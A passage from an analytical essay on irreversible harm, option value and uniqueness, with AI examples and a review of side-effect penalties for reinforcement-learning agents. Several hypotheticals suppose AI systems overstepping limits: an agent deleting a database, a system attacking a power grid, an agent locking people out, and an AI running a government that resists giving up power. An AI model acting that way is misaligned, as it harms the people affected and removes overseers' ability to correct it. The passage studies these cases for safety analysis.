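The two definitions mostly agree for the climate. The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014) quotes the fifth report's conclusion that most aspects of the climate change caused by carbon dioxide emissions are irreversible, because the added gas stays in the air for so long. People have emitted most of it within about two centuries, and some of the warming will last much longer.

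They disagree about things that happen fast. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, wipes a company's customer database in nine seconds, and the staff restore it from a backup in six hours. The recovery took 2,400 times as long as the damage. Under the fifth report's comparison without its timescale, the deletion would be irreversible, and so would almost any other fast digital harm, including a website crash fixed within hours. A craft that dies out over forty years and takes forty years to revive would count as reversible.

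Under the IPCC's timescale, the deletion doesn't count as irreversible, because six hours is far shorter than a century. Nearly every other harm that a computer system causes directly would also be excluded, even one that takes thirty years to repair. The IPCC chose its timescale for ice sheets and oceans, so a rule about software needs a different one.

The sixth report's comparison is the better one to borrow because it allows for a choice of time scale, although its glossary doesn't specify which to use. Six hours without a database is a nuisance over a company's financial year, but the backup may come too late for a patient whose surgeon needs an allergy record during an emergency operation.

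The speed of damage still matters to safety for other reasons. Nobody can step in during a nine-second deletion, and fast failures can recur before people have repaired the last one. One deletion a day would leave the company without its database a quarter of the time, and five a day would be more than the staff could repair.

Both IPCC definitions also count only recovery through natural processes. That is reasonable for a glacier, but no natural process brings back a deleted file. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post on when to keep one's options open, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade once people stopped causing them, and how far people could reverse them by trying. A false rumour spread by a chatbot may fade as people forget it, although a campaign to correct it might achieve little. A false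 entry in a credit register never fades, but a clerk can correct it in five minutes. A single figure for recovery time hides this difference, which affects what a regulator should do. With the register, the regulator has to make sure that somebody is responsible for the correction.

### When the way back is longer

Restoration cost is easy to underestimate when a system shows hysteresis, meaning its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. For example, a lake might turn murky when its phosphorus rises above 10 units and clear again only when the phosphorus falls below 4. At 7 units, the lake may be clear or murky, depending on which threshold it crossed last. If farmers raise the phosphorus from 9 to 11, they can't clear the lake by bringing it back to 9.

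Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023) reports that Greenland's ice sheet would take much longer to regrow than it is now taking to melt, because ice forms by a very different mechanism from the one that melts it. Regrowth would also require global temperatures below the pre-industrial level, not just a return to it. If the Amazon rainforest turned into something like savannah, recovery would not be viable for several centuries, even if temperatures were brought back down to today's level.

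Researchers differ on whether hysteresis alone makes a change irreversible. In the literature that Buhr and colleagues reviewed, Lenton calls a change irreversible if recovery takes more than returning conditions to below the tipping point. By that definition the lake's murkiness is irreversible, even though cutting the phosphorus to 3 units would clear it. Gordon and colleagues reserve the word for a collapse from which no recovery is possible. Their usage is better for precautionary rules, because a lake that needs a bigger clean-up than expected is a different problem from one that nobody can ever clean.

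Sunk costs can produce hysteresis in an economy. Suppose a local newspaper that already has presses and staff can survive on 20,000 subscribers, while a newcomer would need 35,000 to justify buying presses and hiring people. Readers move to an AI news service, subscriptions fall to 18,000, and the newspaper closes. Another 2,000 subscribers would have saved it, but replacing it would take another 17,000. If readers grow tired of the AI service and 25,000 of them want a newspaper again, that will still be too few to start one.

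Uncertainty can widen this gap, because investors want a higher return when they can't get their money back. Using data on American manufacturing, Caballero and Pindyck estimate in *Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution* that when industry-wide uncertainty doubles, the return investors demand on new capital rises by about 20 per cent. An industry emptied by AI may therefore recover slowly even after conditions improve, particularly if investors suspect that the next model will empty it again.

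Hysteresis is also hard to detect in advance. Rosier and colleagues, in a 2021 article quoted by Buhr and colleagues, write that without prior knowledge of a system, the only way to tell whether it has passed a tipping point is generally to reverse the pressure on it. Nobody can run that test on Greenland, but a hospital or bank that relies on an AI system often can, by switching the system off for a weekend and seeing whether the staff can still cope. The test disrupts work, and a weekend may be too short to reveal every problem, but it gives better evidence of reversibility than an untested plan.

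### How close a long loss comes to a permanent one

Recovery time can also be used to calculate how much worse a harm would be if it were permanent. Economists usually give later losses less weight than earlier ones by applying a discount rate. At 1 per cent a year, a loss next year counts for about 1 per cent less than the same loss today. The right rate has long been disputed, especially for losses that fall on people not yet born, but the arithmetic is the same whichever rate is used.

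Take a harm that removes something worth *v* a year for *T* years, and a yearly discount rate *r*. The total loss, valued today, is

*v* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

where e is the constant 2.718. If the loss never ends, the exponential term disappears and the total is *v*/*r*. Dividing one by the other gives the temporary loss as a share of the permanent one:

1 − e^(−*rT*)

| Length of the loss | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 1% | Rate of 3% |
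|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| 30 years | 3% | 26% | 59% |
| 300 years | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 3,000 years | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At an annual discount rate of 1 per cent, a loss that lasts 300 years is 95 per cent as bad as a permanent one. A government using that rate has little reason to argue over whether damage is permanent, because the answer changes the total by only a twentieth. At 0.1 per cent, the same 300-year loss is only 26 per cent as bad as a permanent one. At zero, a permanent loss is infinite, so any temporary loss is negligible by comparison. The distinction between very long and permanent losses therefore matters most to people who give future generations nearly the same weight as themselves.

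The formula assumes that the yearly loss stays constant. If what was lost would have grown more valuable by *g* a year, *r* − *g* replaces *r*, as long as *r* is larger than *g*. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, the column for 1 per cent applies, and a loss of 30 years falls from 59 per cent of a permanent one to 26 per cent. The percentage falls because later years now count for more, which makes the permanent loss larger, and not because the 30-year loss has become smaller.

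Often nobody knows how long a loss will last. It may be more natural to think of a yearly recovery rate *h*, roughly the chance in each year that the loss ends. The expected loss is then *v*/(*r* + *h*), and its share of a permanent loss is

*r* / (*r* + *h*)

The same formula covers a loss that fades steadily, with a fraction *h* of what remains (the recovery rate) disappearing each year. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, the share is 50 per cent if the recovery rate is 1 per cent and 9 per cent if it is 10 per cent.

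A recovery rate of 1 per cent means the loss lasts 100 years on average. A loss certain to last 100 years has a higher share, 63 per cent, so a planner who puts the average duration into the earlier formula will overstate the harm. The share is lower when the duration is uncertain because some losses end early, and the extra years of very long losses add little after discounting.

Uncertainty about the recovery rate works in the other direction, and is probably more important for the gravest harms. Suppose half of experts believe that a social change has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, and the other half believe that it will never end. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the expected loss is 9 per cent of the loss from a permanent change on the first view and 100 per cent on the second. The correct method is to average these shares, which gives 55 per cent, nearly all of it from the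 possibility that the change is permanent. Averaging the recovery rates instead gives 5 per cent a year and a share of only 17 per cent. An estimate of the average recovery rate is therefore close to useless when there is a serious chance of no recovery.

### Who pays, and whose lifetime counts

Relational reversibility applies to both restoration cost and time to recovery. One of the Tanzanian biofuel projects destroyed a swamp that villagers depended on for water in the dry months, and some then had to walk as far as ten kilometres for water. Restoring the swamp would have required heavy earth-moving machinery, which a company can hire but the villagers could not. The company went bankrupt five years after it started the plantation, and the land passed to another investor, who planned to raise livestock there.

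The restoration cost does not cap the loss in this case, because the villagers who went without water could not pay for the repair. The company had the clearest duty to pay, but it had gone bankrupt. A rule that graded the harm by the company's restoration cost would have put it near the reversible end of the scale, even though the villagers would still have had to walk for water.

A large AI developer's promise to repair any damage its system does, even if sincere, is least reliable for the largest harms, when people would need it most. Those harms are the most likely to cost more to repair than the company owns.

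How close a 30-year loss comes to being permanent depends on whether one counts institutions or people, and on how old the people are. A society may expect to last for centuries, so at a discount rate of 1 per cent, the loss is 26 per cent as large as a permanent one. For someone with 60 years left to live, it is 57 per cent as large as a loss lasting the rest of their life. For someone with 30 years left, it lasts the rest of their life.

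A temporary loss may also include permanent ones. Buhr and colleagues give the example of melting ice, which may return on a geological timescale. They argue that if species die out before it does, calling the whole change reversible amounts to treating biodiversity as dispensable. On a smaller scale, a two-day power cut can kill a patient by stopping their ventilator. The grid's recovery time is two days under any definition, but that figure does not apply to the patient's death.

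It seems better to list the permanent losses separately, with their number and probability, and to grade the rest by how long it lasts. The longest recovery time anywhere in the chain should not set the grade, because almost every large disruption leads to somebody's death somewhere. Almost all of them would then count as irreversible, and the every-harm objection would return.

### When nobody is left to restore

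Both measures rest on the assumption that someone will still be able to do the restoring. A severe enough harm can undermine this. For example, a region might have 100 a year to spend on repairs and a power grid that would normally cost 40 to restore. An attack by an AI system disables the grid, halves the region's budget, and doubles the price of the work because suppliers have lost power too. The repair now costs 80 and the region has 50, although the damage would have been easy to reverse on the figures from before the attack.

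Estimates of restoration cost should use the prices and resources that will exist after the harm. They should also account for the scale of the disaster. A city that loses power can usually borrow engineers and equipment from its neighbours, but if every city loses power in the same week, none will have help to spare, and the factories that make spare parts may have stopped. Repairing a hundred simultaneous blackouts would therefore cost much more than repairing a hundred separate ones.

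Restoration cost fails as a measure in the extreme case of human extinction. Mäler and Fisher's limiting case, a cost that grows without bound, works for a marsh because there is still a town that might want it back and find the price too high. After extinction, nobody is left to pay for restoration, so the cost is undefined rather than infinite. It may appear as an empty cell in a table of risks, which a hurried analyst could read as zero. Anyone who grades harms by restoration cost therefore has to decide separately to place extinction at the top of the scale. Recovery time works somewhat better. The recovery rate is zero, so the share of the permanent loss is 100 per cent at any positive discount rate, but the formula doesn't help determine how large that loss is.

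People may also survive a harm but lose the power to reverse it. A ruler who has abolished elections could restore them next month for the cost of printing ballots, but the citizens could not do so with any amount they could afford. People who had lost control of an AI system that ran their government would be in the same position if the system resisted giving up power. Money is a poor measure of the obstacles such people face. Verbruggen similarly argues that cost-benefit analysis is useful for simpler decisions but works poorly for highly complex ones, where the main trade-offs are no longer monetary.

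In such cases it is more informative to estimate the chance that people who want to reverse the change will regain the power to do so. If that chance is one in a thousand each year and the discount rate is 1 per cent, the loss is 91 per cent as bad as a permanent one, even though the ballot papers would cost very little.

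## Loss of options

Economists who study irreversibility have mostly asked which choices a decision removes, and less often what it would cost to repair the damage. Logging an old forest removes every later choice about how to use it. By this measure, the importance of an irreversible step depends on the value of the choices it removes, which depends on how much people would have learned before making them.

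### The redwood forest

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) brought this argument into environmental economics. In the paper's example, which Sunstein retells, the authorities have to decide whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing how much either use will be worth. If they keep the forest, they can still log it later if the timber turns out to be worth more, but they can't undo the logging if recreation does. Arrow and Fisher conclude that it is worth paying something to wait for the missing information, and that the expected benefits of logging "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

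The argument doesn't assume that the authorities are fond of forests or averse to risk. It holds even if they care only about the average outcome, because they can use what they learn only if they have kept the forest.

Fisher later generalised the case. Option value attaches to the reversible choice when three conditions hold:

- people are uncertain about the future costs and benefits of the alternatives;
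- they can expect the uncertainty to shrink with time;
- at least one of the alternatives is irreversible.

Sunstein bases the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on these conditions. He compares the regulator to an investor who buys land with gold under it while the gold still costs too much to extract. The purchase pays off only if extraction becomes cheaper, but without the land the investor could not mine at all. The judge Richard Posner similarly argues for modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions now, because they would make it cheaper to slow global warming later if it turns out to be severe.

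Fisher and Krutilla (1983) use the same reasoning in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* to give an early answer to the every-harm objection. They grant that nobody can go back to the moment before a decision, but point out that people can often still change its consequences. A manufacturer who makes too much this month can make less next month. The choice between preserving Yellowstone's geysers and using them to generate electricity, however, can be reversed in only one direction. If the United States preserves them and later needs the energy badly, Congress can repeal the park's protection. If it drills for the hot water, the underground pressure will eventually fall too low for the geysers to erupt, and they could not be restarted even if Congress restored the protection.

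### A year's wait

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI system run the country's power grid. The system would save 20 million in its first year. After that, it has a 0.9 chance of saving another 80 million and a 0.1 chance of a failure that costs 400 million. In millions, proceeding now is worth

20 + 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 400 = 52

Another country is already trying the system, and its results will arrive within a year. If the government waits for them, it gives up the first 20 but can proceed only if the news is good. Waiting is worth

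0.9 × 80 = 72

The government should therefore wait, even though proceeding has a clearly positive expected value. Neither figure includes an extra penalty for irreversibility. Waiting has the higher expected value because the government has counted the choice it will have next year. Option value therefore supports more caution than a calculation that leaves out later choices would, but no more than a complete calculation of expected value would.

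Now suppose the government can undo the failure at a cost of *c*, which is at most 400. Proceeding is then worth 92 − 0.1*c*, and waiting is better only if *c* is greater than 200. A failure that costs 150 to undo does not justify waiting, even though it would wipe out everything the system could save.

The foreign trial may also end without a clear result. Say it settles the question with probability *q*. If it doesn't, the government's best choice next year is to proceed blind, which is worth 32. Waiting is then worth

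72*q* + 32(1 − *q*) = 32 + 40*q*

If nobody can undo the failure, this exceeds 52 only when *q* is greater than one half. When *q* is lower, the government should proceed at once, even though the possible harm is just as irreversible.

Together, the two thresholds mean that waiting is better when *q* × *c* is greater than 200. If undoing the failure costs 250, for instance, waiting is better only if the trial has more than an 80 per cent chance of settling the question. The better decision can therefore differ between two failures with the same restoration cost if research is likely to settle the question in only one of the cases.

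### Two quantities called option value

Economists use "option value" for more than one quantity, and the differences affect what a regulator should do. One tradition began with Arrow and Fisher, and another comes from the theory of business investment, where Dixit and Pindyck treated a firm's chance to invest as a financial option. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how the two relate. Fisher later argued that they were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed that they differ. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes them by what the decision-maker expects to be able to do later.

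| What the government expects | Proceed now | Hold back now |
|---|---|---|
| It must decide now or never | 52 | 0 |
| It can proceed next year but will learn nothing | 52 | 32 |
| It can proceed next year and will learn first | 52 | 72 |

Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has waited, which here is 72 − 32 = 40. Traeger's "simple option value" is the value of being able to proceed later without having learned anything, which is 32 − 0 = 32. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the best result when the government can wait and learn, minus the best result when it must decide now or never, which is 72 − 52 = 20.

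Traeger shows that the 52 from proceeding should be compared with the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value, which is 72. A regulator who compared it with only the quasi-option value of 40 would wrongly go ahead. The Dixit-Pindyck value is easier to use. If it is positive, the decision-maker should wait, and in this example its value of 20 is also the most that the government should pay to be able to wait. But it doesn't measure how much of the gain depends on research.

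The quasi-option value can be large even when waiting is the worse choice. If the system saved 50 in its first year instead of 20, proceeding would be worth 82 and waiting would still be worth 72. The quasi-option value would stay at 40, while the Dixit-Pindyck value would fall to zero. An advocate of delay therefore has to show that waiting has an option value and also compare that value with what people lose in the meantime.

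### When waiting brings no answer

Fisher's second condition is that uncertainty will shrink with time. The two-period model in *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* likewise supports precaution more often when research is better at reducing uncertainty. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Global Environmental Risks*, doubt that the condition always holds for the climate, because global climate change is a unique event and nobody can repeat it to observe how often it does harm.

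Some questions about AI may have this character. If no other country is trying the grid system, a year's delay might teach the government very little, because the failure appears only in use. It can still try the system on a tenth of the grid. If a failure there does only a tenth of the damage, and the trial reveals whether the system works, the trial is worth

2 + 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 40 = 70

That is nearly as good as waiting for a reliable answer from abroad. But if a failure in one region would bring down the whole grid, the trial is worth only 34, less than proceeding at once. Small trials preserve options only if the harm also stays small, and that is doubtful for a system that can copy itself or that other systems depend on.

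### Probabilities that nobody has

Aldred (2012) argues in *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle* that the option-value argument misrepresents both uncertainty and irreversibility. He means Keynesian uncertainty, where people cannot put numbers on the probabilities. In that case, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the grid example have no basis.

A defender can reply that the government doesn't need an exact probability. If the chance of failure is *p*, proceeding is worth 100 − 480*p* and waiting for a certain answer is worth 80 − 80*p*, so waiting is better whenever *p* is above 5 per cent. Officials may be able to judge that the risk is above 5 per cent without knowing how far above. The reply fails if they can't tell a risk of 5 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent, or if they suspect that the worst outcome is one nobody has thought of. They might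 still want to stay flexible, but they couldn't say how much that was worth.

Abandoning probabilities doesn't automatically favour precaution either. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* cites slowing AI research as a case whose consequences are extremely hard to estimate. A slowdown might help prevent human extinction, or it might delay a much better life for millions of people.

Aldred's complaint about irreversibility is harder to answer. Suppose the authorities know for certain that the redwood forest is worth more standing. The quasi-option value of keeping it is then zero, because they have nothing to learn, yet logging it would still be a permanent loss. An economist can correctly answer that these authorities don't need a special principle to tell them not to log, but in doing so concedes that option value measures what a decision-maker might gain from a change of mind, not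 how bad the loss is. In *Justifying precautionary policies* (2013), Aldred therefore grounds precaution in a combination of uncertainty and incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between what people lose and what they gain. Sunstein partly agrees, and thinks option value suits climate change better than it suits the extinction of a species.

### Research as a reason to relax

Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting science to improve is not always a reason to be more careful until it does, though people often assume it is. Better information will make later decisions more accurate, so people can expect to be better off and may need to do less now.

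Suppose a town will need a sea wall in ten years, on either its northern or its southern shore, and that the wall will cost 100. If the town will never find out which shore needs it, it has to save 200 and build on both. If a survey next year will show which shore, it has to save only 100, so the prospect of better information halves the amount the town has to plan for today.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a good that people can consume now but that may do damage later, while science gradually reveals how much damage. They find that this progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. In the family of utility functions that economists use most,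 the condition holds only when relative risk aversion is below one, and many economists assume a higher figure.

In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich (2003) treat the precautionary principle as efficient only under certain conditions. In *Precautionary principle*, they name three effects that may support it: the irreversibility effect, which Arrow and Fisher described; the precautionary effect, which comes from prudence; and the ambiguity aversion effect, which comes from people's dislike of unknown probabilities. They also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for instance to protect an industry from foreign competition.

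These results weaken the case for flexibility most when people choose how much of something to do and can adjust later, as with a country's total spending on AI training. They weaken it less when the choice is all or nothing and can't be undone. In Fisher and Krutilla's model of land development, the option value of preservation is never negative, and people should preserve a larger share of the land when they expect to learn more about its value.

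### When fewer options are better

Flexibility helps only those who will use it well. Sunstein observes that people sometimes choose to give it up, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not steer towards the Sirens. A government may likewise want to bind its successors if it expects them to be short-sighted or to give in to an interest group. Sunstein calls the benefit of binding oneself in advance "precommitment value".

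The grid example can include both kinds of value. Suppose the foreign trial reveals that the system will fail, but by then its supplier has so much influence that the government approves it anyway with probability 0.3. Waiting is then worth

72 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 400 = 60

A law against approving a system that has failed its trial would bring this back to 72, so the law would be worth up to 12. Without the law, waiting is worse than proceeding at once if the chance that the government gives in is above one half, because it loses the first year's savings and will probably suffer the failure anyway.

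Officials may also formally have an option but no real intention of using it. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, considered what happens when an American agency starts building before it has studied the environmental effects, and suspected an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". An injunction that stops the work early can therefore protect a choice that the agency would still formally have later. The same concern applies when a ministry may switch off an AI system at any time but has reorganised all its work around it.

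Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, argue for precautionary caps based on a similar weakness in government. In their model, an activity brings benefits but also builds up a stock, such as carbon in the air. Once the stock passes a tipping point, society faces a constant risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the tipping point is at the starting level or a higher one.

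Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that society has not yet crossed the tipping point. If the probability that it has crossed starts at a half, and the risk of catastrophe beyond that point is 5 per cent a year, twenty years without a catastrophe reduce the probability to about a quarter. A planner who takes this evidence into account has more reason to be careful, because there is probably still something to protect. But in the model, power passes to a series of officials who each take office with the same fixed belief and ignore this evidence.

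Officials who overestimate the probability that the tipping point has already been crossed act too boldly, because holding back achieves nothing after that point. Guillouet and Martimort prove that in this case a temporary cap on early activity improves welfare if the higher of the two possible tipping points is close enough or far enough away. Politicians who thought dangerous AI was already unstoppable would have the same motive to race ahead, and a cap would restrain them too.

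If officials are instead too optimistic, the best rule in the model may be a minimum level of activity, which Guillouet and Martimort call a reverse precautionary principle. A legislature would therefore need to know which way its successors will err before it binds them. Sunstein similarly argues that any binding commitment may create problems that call for another. Guillouet and Martimort expect institutions with long memories, such as independent agencies, to have less need for blunt caps.

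### How many options, and whose?

Fisher and Krutilla call it a central postulate of welfare economics that more choice is a gain and less choice a loss. Applying this requires counting every option people can still reach, including those that take several steps. The owners of a redwood forest can keep it or clear it for a farm, a housing estate or a factory. Once loggers clear it, the owners have fewer options, though they may seem to have more, because they can still choose among the other three but can no longer have the forest.

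That count also ignores how much each option is worth. A diner loses nothing when a restaurant drops a dish they would never have ordered. Option value accounts for this by weighting each option by how much people might want it later, but they have to be able to imagine the option first. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of a wild relative of corn that botanists found in a remote part of Mexico where development was planned. Unlike farmed corn, it doesn't need replanting every year, and a successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year. Nobody could have listed perennial corn as an option before botanists found it.

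The party that decides may also differ from the party that loses the options. Suppose the supplier of the grid system collects all the savings and the public bears the loss from a failure. For the supplier, proceeding now is worth 92 and waiting is worth 72, so it will not wait. It would wait only if it bore more than half of the loss. On the earlier figures, the public's option is worth keeping, but the supplier gains nothing from keeping it.

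Sunstein warns that keeping an option open may also burden the poorest most, for example when strict rules on genetic engineering deprive poor countries of its benefits. Simply adding up everyone's options can also hide losses. A ruler who seizes control of the courts and the army gains many choices that citizens lose, so the total might hardly change.

### Formulas for artificial agents

Between 2018 and 2020, AI researchers tried to calculate the loss of options so that an artificial agent could avoid causing it. They worked with reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns to collect a numerical reward. An agent rewarded only for reaching the far side of a room may knock over a vase on the way, because nobody thought to include the vase in the reward.

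Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for states of the world that the agent can no longer reach as easily as before. Write *R*(*x*, *s*) for how easily it can get from state *x* to state *s*, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. If there are *N* possible states, the penalty is

(1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

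where Σ means adding up over all states *s*. Only losses count, since the maximum turns every gain into zero.

A room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four. If the time needed to reach a state is ignored, breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the other raises the penalty to 0.75, so the second vase adds half as much as the first. These figures would be the same if one vase were priceless and the other cheap, because the formula, when it weights all states equally, measures only the share of states that are out of reach.

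The choice of baseline can also give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things, such as by eating the food on a table. If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues later reduced both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

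Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace the list of states with a set of other goals that the agent might have had. Write *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) for how well the agent could pursue goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty is

Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

and the agent maximises its ordinary reward minus a multiple of this sum. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, which discourages it from acquiring power. In simple grid worlds, randomly generated goals were enough to prevent many side effects.

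Both formulas measure what the agent can still do. An agent that locks people out of a building and keeps the key has lost no options of its own. The attainable-utility formula might penalise it for gaining control, but neither formula counts the choices that the people outside have lost. The calculations also work better in small simulated worlds than for an AI agent with access to a company's email and databases, because nobody can list all the possible states of those systems.

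More recent work keeps parts of this idea. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and gives it lower priority than keeping the off switch available but higher priority than doing the task. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that aims to increase people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals, with extra weight for those least able to do so. This correctly measures people's options rather than the agent's, but it requires the agent to have a good model of what people can do.

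### Attacks that nobody can unpublish

A decision about publishing dangerous research has the same structure. Suppose two AI companies, each testing an unreleased model, separately find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They announce that the weaknesses exist but share the details, including the methods and the names of the algorithms, only with their government. Newer standards without these weaknesses are already available, but many organisations haven't switched to them.

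The companies can publish the methods next year if they hold them back now, but they can't withdraw them once other people have copies. Fisher's other two conditions also seem to hold. Nobody outside a small group knows how much damage an attacker could do, and estimates should improve as more cryptographers study the problem.

Waiting would probably make sense even if nobody learned anything, because the harm from publication should shrink as organisations replace the vulnerable systems. Suppose publication has the same payoffs as the grid system, but a year's delay reduces the possible loss from 400 to 40. Publishing now is worth 52. Publishing next year, with no new information, is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 40 = 68. In Traeger's terms, nearly all the benefit of waiting is then simple option value, and very little comes from learning. That benefit depends on organisations actually replacing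 the systems.

While the details remain secret, independent researchers can't check the methods or look for defences, and network operators don't know which of their systems to replace first. The announcement is irreversible, since every capable group now knows there is something to find. Governments that know the details can protect their own networks, but could also use the weaknesses to attack other people's.

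The option may not last either. If two companies can find the weaknesses separately, a third group plausibly can too, and the companies can't control when. If criminals find them during the delay, the delay will have protected the organisations that had already switched, but hurt those that would have switched sooner had they known which algorithms were weak.

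## Uniqueness of what is lost

Option value doesn't explain why people mourn the extinction of a species they never expected to use. Sunstein therefore adds a second conception of irreversible harm, from environmental ethics, in which a loss is irreversible if the good was qualitatively distinctive and has no real substitute. Such a good is incommensurable with money, because people don't value the two on a common scale. For example, parents who considered their child equal to some sum of money would have a strange idea of what a child is.

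Sunstein does not treat distinctive goods as infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect an endangered species, and they take some precautions for their children but not others. Option value gives regulators a reason to pay a premium, but this conception does not imply "any particular approach". Precautions can also destroy distinctive goods. If a court closes a logging road to protect one forest, loggers may be unable to remove diseased trees that will infect others. Sunstein thinks the idea helps officials see more clearly why they can't dismiss some losses as mere costs.

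This account combines incommensurability with uniqueness, but a thing can have one property without the other. Blood for a transfusion is incommensurable with money because patients don't value it in the way people value money, but it is replaceable because any bag of matching blood will do. The only surviving copy of a stamp is unique, but cash may fully compensate a speculator for giving it up. In 1987 the United States Supreme Court said that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages", which Sunstein takes as an implicit recognition of incommensurability. Even when money is not an adequate remedy, though, replanting might be. A loss is irreversible in Sunstein's second sense only if nothing else, in money or in kind, can take the place of what was lost.

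### The same thing or the same function

Verbruggen grades reversibility by duration and revoking cost, and also judges substitutes by whether they keep a system working. Pols and Romijn contrast this functional standard with strict identity. Under strict identity, new escargot tongs cannot replace a broken pair, no matter how well they grip snails.

Public policy often uses the functional standard. The European Union's No Net Loss initiative allows developers to destroy an ecosystem if they offset the damage by protecting or increasing biodiversity elsewhere. Pols and Romijn object that a community may value a sacred grove as that particular grove, so planting another doesn't make up for its loss. Westeren accepts offsetting only for places with which nobody has built such a relationship. The two positions are similar, since both depend on why people valued the place.

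Westeren traces the underlying difficulty to the environmental philosopher Eric Katz. If people value a thing only for its properties, anything else with the same properties should serve equally well. Anyone who believes in irreplaceable value must therefore find a property that no replacement could have, or explain how people can value a thing for more than its properties.

### Origins

Elliot, in *Faking Nature*, finds such a property in a thing's origin. He imagines a company that wants to clear sand dunes to mine rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to restore them afterwards. He supposes the restoration is perfect, so that even close inspection would not reveal the mining. He compares the result to a birthday present that looks like a Vermeer but turns out to be an exact copy of one that no longer exists. If someone secretly swapped a real Vermeer for a perfect copy, the owner would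 lose something without noticing. The restored dunes likewise lack the continuous natural history of the originals.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argues in *Green Political Theory* (1992) that some things are irreplaceable. An artificial watercourse would not replace a wild river, and a genetically engineered bird would be worth less than the extinct species it copied. He thinks people need a setting for their lives that they did not make themselves, and that natural things provide it.

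In *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Light (1998) rejects the analogy with art forgery and argues that malicious restoration should be morally assessed separately from other kinds. A restorer who is open about what happened to the dunes is not a forger. But an honestly labelled copy of a Vermeer still isn't a Vermeer, so part of Elliot's argument still holds.

Westeren's more damaging objection is that it is hard to say what counts as natural when people are part of nature, and that man-made practices have as good a claim to uniqueness as rivers do. A special history doesn't guarantee uniqueness either, because the poet Hopkins may have owned several of the pens that survive. Elliot establishes that a perfect copy can lack something worth having, but he doesn't say how much it is worth, and he concedes that its loss is no "knock-down argument" against the mine.

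### Particular things

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. People may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo could have made an even better statue, of Eve, but only by destroying his *David* and reusing its rare material. On Cohen's view, people should keep *David*. A large enough gain could outweigh the bias, but people would still have reason to regret what they gave up.

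Pugh and colleagues doubt that mere existence matters this much. If Michelangelo had finished *Eve* this morning and wanted to turn her into something better, the case for letting him would be much stronger. *David* seems to merit protection because people have admired it for so long. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge acts by their outcomes can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, adds the counterexamples of a sandcastle and a pleasant sensation. Both are valuable for more than their consequences, but people have no reason to preserve the sandcastle for ever, or to hold on to the sensation when they could have a more pleasant one.

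Westeren bases irreplaceable value mainly on relationships. A person fleeing a house fire saves the family cat and an inherited necklace before a television that cost far more, because no other cat or necklace has the same history with that person. Similarly, a community may have kept an object at the centre of its life for generations. Its members would know that a replica did not connect them with their ancestors. Outsiders who find the object dull still have a reason to protect it if they care about the community.

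### The every-harm objection again

Appealing to uniqueness raises the every-harm objection again, because every person and, strictly speaking, every object is unique. Westeren mentions snowflakes, each of which has a unique combination of properties, though nobody needs to regret its melting.

One can narrow the class of unique goods by counting only goods that people have reason to value as particulars, only the last member of a kind, or only goods that other goods depend on. These three criteria give different results for the death of one person, the loss of a language and the extinction of humanity.

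| What counts | One human death | Loss of a language | Extinction of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods valued as particulars | Yes | Yes, if people value that very language | Yes for each death; disputed for humanity as a whole |
| The last of a kind | No | Yes | Yes |
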